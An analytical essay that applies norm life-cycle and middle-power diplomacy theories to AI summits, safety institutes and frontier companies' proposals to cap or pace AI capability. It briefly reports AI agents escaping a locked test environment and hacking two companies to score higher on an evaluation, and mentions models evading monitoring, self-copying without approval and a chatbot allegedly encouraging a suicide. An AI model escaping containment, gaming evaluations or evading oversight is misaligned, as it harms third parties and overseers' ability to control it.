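# Norm life-cycle and middle-power diplomacy theories applied to AI governance

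## The two theories and the AI summits and institutions they are applied to

The norm life cycle and middle-power diplomacy are two theories from international relations. The norm life cycle explains how a new standard of conduct takes hold among states. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set it out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), with women's suffrage and the laws of war as their main cases. Middle-power diplomacy explains how states that are not great powers influence international affairs, mostly by picking a few issues and building coalitions around them. Its best-known academic version is in *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), a book about Australia and Canada by Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Nossal.

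Since 2023, governments have held a series of AI summits, signed declarations at them and founded public institutes to test AI models. Most of the host countries do not build the most capable models, which come mainly from companies in the United States and China. AI diplomacy is a natural place to try out both theories because states with little control over the technology are promoting standards for how others should develop it. The fit is imperfect, though, because Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about standards for the behavior of states, and much of the conduct at issue in AI is that of a few companies.

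### What a norm is and how to recognize one

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Behavior is "appropriate" in this sense only if some community approves of those who keep to it and disapproves of those who don't. Eating lunch around noon is common but isn't a norm, because nobody thinks less of a person who eats at three. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist James Fearon's formula for a norm: good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B and C. The "given identity" is that of the actors the norm applies to, which may be all states, only those that think of themselves as liberal, or only European ones.

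The candidate norms in AI governance apply to different actors. One for states would be that a responsible government has an institute that can test advanced AI models. One for frontier companies, the few firms that develop the most capable models, would be that a responsible developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The 2024 summit in Seoul promoted both. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, the summit's two main results were an agreement among leaders to set up a network of safety institutes and voluntary safety commitments by companies.

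"AI safety" and "responsible AI" are each too broad to be a single norm. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against calling sovereignty or slavery a norm, because each is a set of separate rules that can change at different speeds. A government might accept a rule about testing and reject one about sharing the results.

Calling something a norm does not mean approving of it. Racial superiority and the divine right of kings were once norms, and the people who promoted them thought they were good.

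Evidence that a norm exists has to be indirect, because approval and disapproval are partly in people's heads. Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. In their example, the United States kept its land mines in South Korea in the 1990s while a movement to ban mines gathered support, and American officials kept explaining why Korea was a special case. They would have had nothing to explain without a norm against mines, so the norm existed before it changed what the United States did.

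The theory needs this separation of the norm from the behavior because a norm inferred from behavior cannot then be used to explain that behavior. The separation also means that observers of AI governance can look for norms in the reasons actors give for falling short of a standard. A government that gives reasons for refusing to sign a summit declaration, or a company that explains why a promised safety report is late, is treating the standard as something it has to answer to. Such excuses are evidence that a norm exists, but they are rather poor evidence that it is strong, because they are easy to give.

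Silence is harder to interpret because it can mean either that there is no norm, so nobody bothers to justify anything, or that a norm is so fully accepted that nobody thinks of breaking it. To tell the two apart, one has to look at what people do and at whether an earlier argument has died down.

### The life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. The actors who advance the norm, and their motives, change from stage to stage.

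| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working from an organizational platform | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted the norm, international organizations, activist networks | Among the states that follow: legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialization |
| Internalization | Professions and bureaucracies | Little conscious motive, since compliance has become routine | Training, repetition, habit |

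A norm entrepreneur is a person, group or government that works to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and became convinced that armies should treat the wounded, and those who care for them, as neutrals. Dunant had to argue against commanders' view that captured medics and supplies were spoils of war. New norms always have to compete with older ones in this way, and entrepreneurs spend much of their effort on framing, or finding language that makes a familiar practice look wrong. They also need an organizational platform, a body or forum from which to promote the norm. Dunant helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Other entrepreneurs work inside an existing organization such as the United Nations, whose other work shapes what they can promote.

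Emergence ends at the tipping point, when enough states have adopted the norm for others to follow without pressure from their own citizens. It also matters which states adopt it, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states. For example, a ban on land mines would achieve little if only countries with no mines signed it.

The cascade follows the tipping point. Adopters use praise, censure and peer pressure, sometimes backed by material rewards and penalties, to get others to follow, a process called socialization. Governments give in because international approval helps them look legitimate to their own citizens, because they want to show that they belong to a group of states they admire, and because leaders like to be well thought of. The Red Cross continued its work at this stage, teaching armies the new rules and publicizing violations.

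A norm is internalized once people follow it as a matter of course. For example, few people now debate whether medics should have immunity in war. Professions do much to internalize norms, since training in law or medicine teaches people what to value as well as what to know.

Separating the stages is useful because they call for different explanations. A scholar should look for a campaign inside the country when studying an early adopter, and for influences from abroad when studying a late one.

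Finnemore and Sikkink illustrate the difference with figures on women's suffrage from a quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. They date the movement's beginning to 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York State. It gained an international platform in 1904 with the International Women's Suffrage Association. By 1930 twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, had adopted women's suffrage, all under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. Some 48 more countries adopted it over the next twenty years, even where governments faced no domestic pressure. The pace rose from roughly one country every four years to more than two a year.

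The acceleration alone would be weak evidence. The two decades after 1930 include a world war and the founding of many new states, which had to write constitutions, and either could have raised the count. Adoption without domestic demand is stronger evidence, because it suggests that governments were responding to one another.

New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage first. Britain and the United States, home to some of the most famous campaigners, followed ten to twenty years later. Powerful states therefore did not impose the norm on weaker ones, which gives some encouragement to anyone who hopes that smaller states can start a norm on AI.

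Suffrage is a seriously limited guide to a norm still in its early years, because scholars identified 1930 as the tipping point only long afterwards. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. They tentatively hypothesize that tipping rarely comes before a third of states have adopted the norm. Many norms never get that far. Temperance never tipped, although many of the people who campaigned for suffrage and against slavery also campaigned for it with similar energy. An observer in 1900 would have had trouble predicting which of these causes would succeed.

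### What counts as a middle power

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the term "middle power" to the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero and finds that it still has no agreed definition, qualifying threshold or list of countries.

One way to identify middle powers is to rank states by population, economic output or military strength and take the ones in the middle. These rankings often differ. In *Middle Power Diplomacy*, a lecture in Santiago, former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans (2011) noted that Australia, which is on everyone's list of middle powers, ranked 13th in the world by economic output and 50th by population. Norway, which is on nearly everyone's list, ranked 25th and 117th. Even a perfect ranking would leave open where the middle begins and ends. Lists from the 1980s included China, France, Britain and Japan because only the United States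 and the Soviet Union ranked above them. Evans preferred to put those four in a separate category of "major powers", along with India and Germany, and by 2011 would have added Brazil.

Cooper, Higgott and Nossal instead defined a middle power by its behavior, as a state that tends to seek multilateral solutions, take compromise positions in disputes and think of itself as a good international citizen. Evans finds this a fairly accurate description of a style of diplomacy but useless as a definition of a kind of state. He considers it circular, because one must already know which states are middle powers to know how they behave. A behavioral definition would also mean that Australia stopped being a middle power from 1996 to 2007, when its conservative government had much less interest in this sort of activism, even though the country had not become weaker.

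In an example of definition by self-description, that government's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, rejected the label and called Australia "a considerable power". Patrick expects similar resistance from India, which regards itself as a future great power, from Brazil, and from France and Britain, former great powers that still have permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

These quarrels matter because Britain, France, Japan and India, all major powers on Evans's list, have each led a large AI initiative. Britain hosted the first AI summit, France the third and India the fourth, while Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7 to start the Hiroshima Process, a set of commitments for developers of the most advanced systems. If Evans's list is right, much of AI diplomacy is not middle-power diplomacy, and its successes are not evidence for the theory.

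Some writers on AI avoid this problem by creating their own definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as an AI middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional standing or a body of regulation that gives it some influence over how companies deploy their models. It sets the frontier threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, a figure taken from California law. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies fall below the threshold on estimated computing power. Britain is hard to classify under any test of this kind because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but its owner is in California. The definition is useful here because it tracks whether a government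 can regulate a model at the point where someone builds it. It also includes countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which older lists often omit and which are drafting some of the most demanding rules in the sample.

A looser definition works better for comparing AI with the older cases. It defines a middle power as a state that cannot impose its preferences on the world but has the means and credibility to lead on some issues, which is close to how Evans describes the states that can practice middle-power diplomacy. A state's status can then vary with the subject. Evans notes that Australia may look like a major power in the South Pacific and nowhere else, and Britain can similarly be a major power in the Security Council and a middle power on AI. But this definition includes almost every sizable state except the United States and China, so a successful summit hosted by one of them does little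 on its own to confirm the theory. Stronger support would require evidence that the host succeeded by the methods the theory describes.

The main method is niche diplomacy, which means concentrating diplomatic resources on the few issues where they can achieve the most. Evans considers this both good tactics and a necessity, because a foreign ministry with limited embassies and specialists cannot pursue every issue, and many workable proposals fail simply because their supporters get tired. After choosing an issue, a middle power looks for partners who share its interest in it, even if they disagree about other things, and may serve as catalyst, facilitator or manager of the resulting coalition. AI may not be a good niche. Patrick lists it among the possible areas for middle-power cooperation but calls it "tricky", because competition between the United States and China leaves other countries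 choosing between following one of them and trying to keep some independence from both.

### The summits and institutions

The main events fall within about four years.

- February 2023, The Hague: the Netherlands hosts the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM.
- November 2023, Bletchley Park: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit, the first of the main series.
- November 2023, London and Washington: Britain and the United States announce the first safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.
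- 21–22 May 2024, Seoul: South Korea and Britain co-host the second AI summit.
- September 2024, Seoul: South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit.
- November 2024, San Francisco: the international network of safety institutes meets for the first time.
- February 2025, Paris: France hosts the AI Action Summit, just after China launches a safety institute of its own, as the German research institute GIGA notes.
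- August 2025, New York: the UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- February 2026, A Coruña: Spain hosts the third REAIM summit.
- February 2026, New Delhi: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, where 88 countries and international organizations adopt a non-binding declaration.
- 6–7 July 2026, Geneva: the UN's Global Dialogue meets for the first time.
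- 21–22 June 2027, Geneva: Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit.

The main summits were first named for safety, then for "action" and then for "impact". Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Brookings' *What Got Lost in the Global AI Summit Circuit* describes a shift from governance and safety toward innovation and the promotion of national AI companies, with safety discussions drifting to side events. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that Paris and New Delhi brought in more countries. Both observations can be correct, which makes it hard to apply the life cycle by counting signatures. The New Delhi text received 88 endorsements, more than the Bletchley Park text, but the two have different emphases,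 so the increase need not mean that any single norm has gained support.

The UN bodies came later and are open to far more countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the first Global Dialogue drew several thousand people from over 170 countries. Days earlier, the 40-member scientific panel had warned that governments might not get the evidence they need until it was too late to act on it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States spoke against the project at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue.

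The hosts of the military summits look much more like the middle powers of the older literature. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain are not on Evans's list of major powers, and neither is Switzerland. Of the four AI summits held so far, only the Seoul summit had a host from outside that list, and South Korea co-hosted it with Britain.

### Who has applied the theories to AI

Few scholars have applied these theories to AI governance. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the field before the first AI summit and found that most work described arrangements or recommended policies, with little attempt to explain them. It cited Finnemore and Sikkink in naming norm entrepreneurship as a subject for future research, but reported only preliminary findings that civil society groups had promoted fundamental rights in EU policymaking.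 *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a similar situation two years later. Much of the writing is about which institutions the world should have, and one survey Natorski cites collected 47 proposals for them.

*The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Pakpahan and Ermansyah, 2025) applies the life cycle directly to the Rome Call, a statement of six ethical principles that the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, issued in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Working from public documents, Pakpahan and Ermansyah identify these organizations and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as the norm entrepreneurs. This is a reasonable account of who promoted the principles. Notably, two of the entrepreneurs are companies whose own conduct the norm would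 govern. The article's use of the stages is less convincing. It treats the Rome Call as a case of emergence, but also as an example of the second stage because the Call engages stakeholders across sectors. In Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme, the second stage begins when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, and entrepreneurs bring a wide range of organizations together well before that.

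Other work addresses related questions without using the life cycle. Huelss and Bode (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, ask how well equipped norm research is to deal with AI and focus on practices outside public view, which a method based on public justifications would tend to miss. Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Adaptive Political Entrepreneurship in Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, study networks of policy entrepreneurs, a related concept from public policy research. *Different fields, different appropriateness?* (2025) examines how China forms a position on AI governance before taking it abroad, a step that comes before most of what Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

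Schwab and colleagues report in their review that writing on middle powers and AI has grown faster, but that it deals with AI governance in general and seldom with the rules these states have adopted for general-purpose models. Much of this writing gives advice, and some of it uses a related theory instead of middle-power diplomacy. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) presents South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states" that can mediate and certify between rival systems of AI governance when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims. Its argument rests on a state's place in a network, whereas Patrick holds that a pivotal position is not enough and that a successful middle power must also be willing to lead and to defend international law. Case studies that compare how particular middle powers have conducted their AI diplomacy are only starting to appear. One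 of them, *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a paper on Britain and South Korea for a British conference that June, still calls the subject understudied. It finds that the two countries, which had run the Seoul summit together, have taken divergent approaches to AI governance because they have different domestic priorities and different ways of hedging between the major powers.

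## Who proposes international AI norms, and how they frame them

A norm's life cycle begins with people who campaign for it. In AI they include scientists, activists, a Vatican academy and, less predictably, the heads of companies the norms would govern. Governments also promote norms, for instance by hosting summits, but they often join a debate that one of these groups has already started.

### What norm entrepreneurs do

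Norm entrepreneurs have to get people to see a problem, and Finnemore and Sikkink think that a lot depends on what the problem is called. Opponents of female genital mutilation won little support while they called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies think well of male circumcision. They won much more once they called it "mutilation" and campaigned against it as violence against women, which people already condemned.

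Many AI proposals ask companies to hold back, which conflicts with the older norm that companies should compete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this conflict after a security failure at the company in 2026. He said that the industry might have to agree to slow down, but in a way that did not feel like "regulatory capture" or "collusion among the frontier labs", according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. In most industries, competitors who agree to hold back their products are running a cartel, so anyone who wants such an agreement for AI has to explain why it would be responsible in this case.

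Norm entrepreneurs sometimes behave improperly on purpose because they are challenging accepted ideas of proper behavior. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences, broke the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that such acts help send a message, especially when those who commit them risk punishment or ostracism. AI protesters have used milder tactics. Fortune reported in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* that in May 2023 some protesters picketed Google DeepMind's London headquarters, while others quoted Altman's warning that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us". In September 2025, a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

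Resigning with a public warning may work better than picketing, because the employee breaks a professional rule of discretion and gives up a very good job, and the public has some reason to think the employee is well informed. In September 2026, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit the industry, saying that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) lists this among the events that suddenly made extinction "the topic of the hour".

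### Motives

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, people's willingness to accept such burdens is hard to explain without empathy, altruism and ideational commitment. By empathy they mean an interest in other people's welfare for its own sake. Altruism is action meant to benefit others even at the risk of significant harm to oneself. Ideational commitment is belief in the values behind a norm, and it can motivate people even if the norm will never affect their own lives.

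AI's norm entrepreneurs have a good deal to gain, which raises doubts about their sincerity. A scientist who warns about AI may get invitations and research money, a campaign group needs donors, and a company has a product to sell. Finnemore and Sikkink partly answer this objection. They observe that many entrepreneurs act on a new understanding of their interests, as suffragists did when they argued that women needed the vote before most women agreed. They also use the term "strategic social construction" for the way entrepreneurs carefully calculate how to change what others want, so calculation does not prove that an entrepreneur is insincere.

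This answer doesn't cover a norm entrepreneur who would profit if the norm spread, such as a company whose rivals would find the rule harder to meet. In that case, it helps to look at what the entrepreneur has given up.

### Scientists, campaigners and the Vatican

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement framed the risk very effectively by placing a fear that many people associated with science fiction next to two dangers on which governments already spend money.

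The statement was not a norm, however, because it did not tell anyone what to do. That is probably why people who wanted to stop AI development and people who were racing ahead with it could both sign it. In the LessWrong post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) complains that the chief executives who signed have since "stepped on the gas", and concludes that the public should ignore whatever AI companies say about risk. The complaint about their speed is fair, but the statement set no standard for them to break, which is as much a weakness of the statement as of the signatories.

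Bengio's later work has mostly gone into establishing the problem. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit and that deliberately makes no policy recommendations. In 2025 Bengio also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design AI systems without goals of their own. Career motives are a weak explanation for this work, since Bengio had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and was warning that the research it recognized might be dangerous. Bengio has gained political influence, though.

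The Global Call for AI Red Lines comes closer to proposing a norm. The journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. The organizers' examples include putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. A red line fits Fearon's formula because it can be stated as "good developers do not do X", and Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that clear and specific norms are more effective. However, the campaign left the choice of lines to governments. Its supporters could back the idea of red lines without agreeing where to draw them, so the hardest persuasion was still to come.

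The Rome Call is broader, with six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Pakpahan and Ermansyah attribute different motives to its promoters. They write that the Pontifical Academy for Life wanted to offer moral guidance and the Food and Agriculture Organization saw AI as a way to raise farm output, and they cite a view that Microsoft and IBM wanted to show they were socially responsible. Floridi favors "soft ethics", an approach based on adaptable rather than rigid principles. This flexibility made the coalition possible, but it also lets a company endorse "transparency" and decide for itself how much to reveal.

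Pakpahan and Ermansyah report that large technology companies often see principles such as transparency and inclusion as limits on innovation or profit, while developing countries may see them as a threat to their technological sovereignty because they depend on technology from richer countries. Pakpahan and Ermansyah consider it unrealistic to expect voluntary adoption without strict regulation. The Vatican contributed a platform and has some advantage in this field because it sells no AI, but its moral standing alone has not removed either objection.

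### The Altman-Brockman proposal and Kaplan's reply

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that they call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". This nearly matches Finnemore and Sikkink's definition of a norm, because it sets out proper conduct for one kind of actor, in this case a "frontier lab".

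They chose perplexity as the metric, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower score, or "loss", means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before and suggested common limits based on them.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is slightly harsh, because they did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but nobody can tell whether a company has exceeded that limit until someone turns it into a number or a test.

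The idea was not new either. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described a push for limits on model intelligence at a conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofits in Berkeley that October. In an earlier essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how fast capabilities grow each year, but argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and would require something like a global surveillance regime.

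Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

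Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by adjusting their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

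Norm researchers would call this contestation, though it is fairly friendly. Kaplan accepts that companies need limits but disputes how to measure compliance. The companies differ more on what to limit. On the same day as the OpenAI essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, noticed that Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it becomes. A company could obey a limit on the pace of progress and still eventually exceed any fixed limit on capability.

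### Can a company be both author and target?

It is normal for actors to write rules for themselves, as governments do whenever they negotiate a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the International Labour Organization, where employers and unions sit alongside governments and influence the norms it promotes.

AI companies that propose norms are in a difficult position because they could start complying at once. Suffragists could not give themselves the vote, and Henry Dunant had no army to restrain, so they had to persuade others. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically suggests that Altman, who runs OpenAI, could do something about the problem himself.

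The companies answer that slowing down alone is too risky for anyone. Amodei and other company leaders and staff had already signed a statement making this point in 2026. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement called for the ability to slow down if necessary, but not for a pause. The argument is reasonable, but it makes motives hard to judge, because a company that sincerely fears disaster and a company that wants to keep its lead both want everyone to slow down together. That is why *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

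Both companies have made some sacrifices. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in training and testing that September came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki admitted that the published loss figures would help competitors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that METR, an independent evaluator, confirmed that publication put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security around its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. These are among the company's most valuable property, so the delay also served its own interests.

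The 14-day wait is less impressive. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks slowing to 85 is a better comparison.

A company can author a norm, and its technical knowledge may make it a useful author, but it is a poor judge of its own compliance. The strongest evidence that a company means what it proposes would be agreeing to let an outsider decide when it has crossed a limit, and the OpenAI essay names no such outsider.

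### Competing frames

Each frame identifies a different problem with AI and favors different rules. The extinction statement uses a catastrophic safety frame, in which the danger is that AI escapes control or helps someone kill on a huge scale, so a responsible developer shows restraint. The Rome Call uses an ethics and rights frame, which is concerned with systems already in use that treat people unfairly or intrusively. That frame applies far beyond frontier companies, to any police force that uses facial recognition or any bank that automates its lending.

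These two frames compete for attention but rarely conflict. The development and access frame is harder to combine with restraint. If the problem is that too few countries and people benefit from AI, a cap on capability can look like an attempt by those ahead to keep others behind. Companies use this frame too. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a future with widely distributed power as the safer one. Altman has also warned against a few powerful players controlling AI, a remark that TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* linked to his rivalry with Amodei.

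The national security frame can make restraint look like a mistake, because a government that slows its own companies may be helping a rival. Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. OpenAI has used the frame while asking for international cooperation. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, its September 2026 proposal for shared global standards, has a section headed "The United States should lead". This framing may help win support from the US government, but it is unlikely to win support from the Chinese government, which a norm on frontier AI also needs.

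Altman and Brockman openly mix frames, looking at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses". This attracts a wider audience but also gives readers reasons to object. If the essay convinces a minister that the most capable systems are vital to national security, the minister has a reason to refuse the limits it recommends.

### Bodily harm and short causal chains

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that norms spread across borders especially well if they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, above all when the causal chain between an act and the harm is short. They made the same claim for norms about legal equality of opportunity. Finnemore and Sikkink use these claims to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance campaign failed. They add that norms against smoking and drinking may have gained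 force when people learned about secondhand smoke and fetal alcohol syndrome.

Temperance is a less convincing example than it seems. Its campaigners constantly pointed to drunken men who beat their wives and children, so they were arguing that drinking led directly to bodily harm to innocent people. The political scientist Richard Price raised another objection, that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons yet attracted a unique prohibition. His later work on land mines supports the hypothesis, since campaigners mobilized people with graphic images of injuries. Bodily harm probably helps campaigners make their case but doesn't guarantee that they will win.

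Frontier AI risk easily meets the part of the hypothesis about bodily harm to innocent victims, since extinction would kill everyone, but it fits poorly with the part about a short causal chain. A company must train a model, the model or a successor must acquire dangerous abilities, the developers must fail to notice or control them, and the system or someone using it must then kill people in large numbers. Experts disagree about several of these steps. Campaigners also can't show photographs of a harm that hasn't happened, as opponents of land mines could with a child who had lost a leg.

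Recent incidents have shortened part of the chain. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents did this without a human attacker, but they damaged computer systems and did not physically hurt anyone. The breach still rattled even Altman, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People who build these systems can imagine the remaining steps to physical harm, but a voter or minister in a country without an AI industry may see only a break-in at a software company.

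Other AI harms fit Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis better. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Weapons that choose their own targets also combine bodily harm with a short causal chain, and racial profiling by facial recognition fits the claim about equality. If the hypothesis is right, norms on these subjects should spread sooner than a limit on perplexity, because the public could not see a company break such a limit. The Red Lines campaign is better placed than the OpenAI proposal because its list of dangers includes the manipulation of children as well as engineered pandemics.

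## Middle powers as catalysts, facilitators and managers

Anyone can propose a norm, but it usually takes a government to convene other governments. Most of the governments that have convened others on AI cannot dictate the outcome. Cooper, Higgott and Nossal's theory describes how such governments still get results. Scholars call it the behavioral model because it defines middle powers by how they act.

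### The behavioral model

*Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (Efstathopoulos, 2018) summarizes the theory in terms of preferences and strategies. In this account, middle powers prefer to act as good international citizens, solve global problems through multilateral agreements, and step in when a crisis threatens stability. They pursue these preferences through niche diplomacy, intellectual and entrepreneurial leadership, and coalitions with like-minded states.

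Evans counts "good international citizenship" as a national interest alongside security and prosperity, rather than as charity. A country that helps its neighbors with their drug problem today can reasonably ask for help with its own environmental problem tomorrow, and a reputation for principle does not hurt its trade. Nossal's test is whether the activity is voluntary, meaning that the country's interests would still have been served if it had stayed out. Hosting an AI summit easily passes this test, but lobbying for access to American chips does not.

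Intellectual leadership means supplying an idea that changes what negotiators think is possible, such as the idea of a public institute that tests companies' AI models. Entrepreneurial leadership means using bargaining skill to get negotiators past a deadlock, for example by getting China and the United States to sign the same text in AI diplomacy. Coalition building depends on both. Efstathopoulos notes that small states are more willing to join a group when no great power dominates it, which gives a middle power an advantage as the organizer.

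The theory was meant as a partial explanation. The political scientist David Rapkin, reviewing Cooper, Higgott and Nossal's book, thought its focus on leadership explained much more when combined with orthodox accounts of international cooperation, which concentrate on great powers.

### Three roles and how to test for them

Cooper and his co-authors divide leadership into the roles of catalyst, facilitator and manager. These roles roughly follow the stages of an initiative, and one country can play more than one of them. A state acting as a catalyst resembles a norm entrepreneur.

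| Role | What the country does | Evidence that it played the role | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Supplies the idea and the political energy that start an initiative | It moved early and at some cost, and others joined because it did | The initiative was already under way, or a great power would have started it anyway |
| Facilitator | Plans and hosts the early meetings, drafts texts and recruits supporters | New participants joined, or rivals accepted a text, because of its efforts | It provided a venue for a coalition that others had put together |
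| Manager | Sets up an institution and keeps it running | Staff, money and a work program outlast the summit, and other countries rely on them | The work stops when attention moves on, or someone else does it |

Each test includes a guess about what would have happened without the country's involvement. These guesses are uncertain, but leaving them out would make the theory far too easy to confirm.

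Evans adds that success depends on opportunity, capacity, creativity and credibility. An initiative has to come when others are ready to support it, and Evans admits that Australia wasted effort in the early 1990s by floating sanctions on Myanmar that few others supported. It also needs enough diplomats and money, and people with the stamina to keep going. Evans attributes the success of Australia's peace plan for Cambodia partly to the long persistence of ministers and officials. Countries that can't force a solution also need creativity to devise one.

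To be credible, a country must make its own choices, so that nobody sees it as a front for a more powerful ally, though Evans sees no problem with having such an ally. It must also follow at home the principles it promotes abroad. Australia could argue for free trade because it was opening its own economy, and its record on race would have undermined its campaign against apartheid if that record had not improved.

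These conditions are useful because observers can check most of them before an initiative succeeds or fails, whereas most of the tests for the three roles require knowing the outcome.

### Britain in 2023

Britain has the best claim to have been a catalyst. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, and five months later the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak had invited China despite objections from his own party. His government had also committed £100 million that spring, months before the declaration, to a taskforce on advanced AI that became the first safety institute.

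Other governments followed. The United States announced its own institute during the week of the summit, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings.

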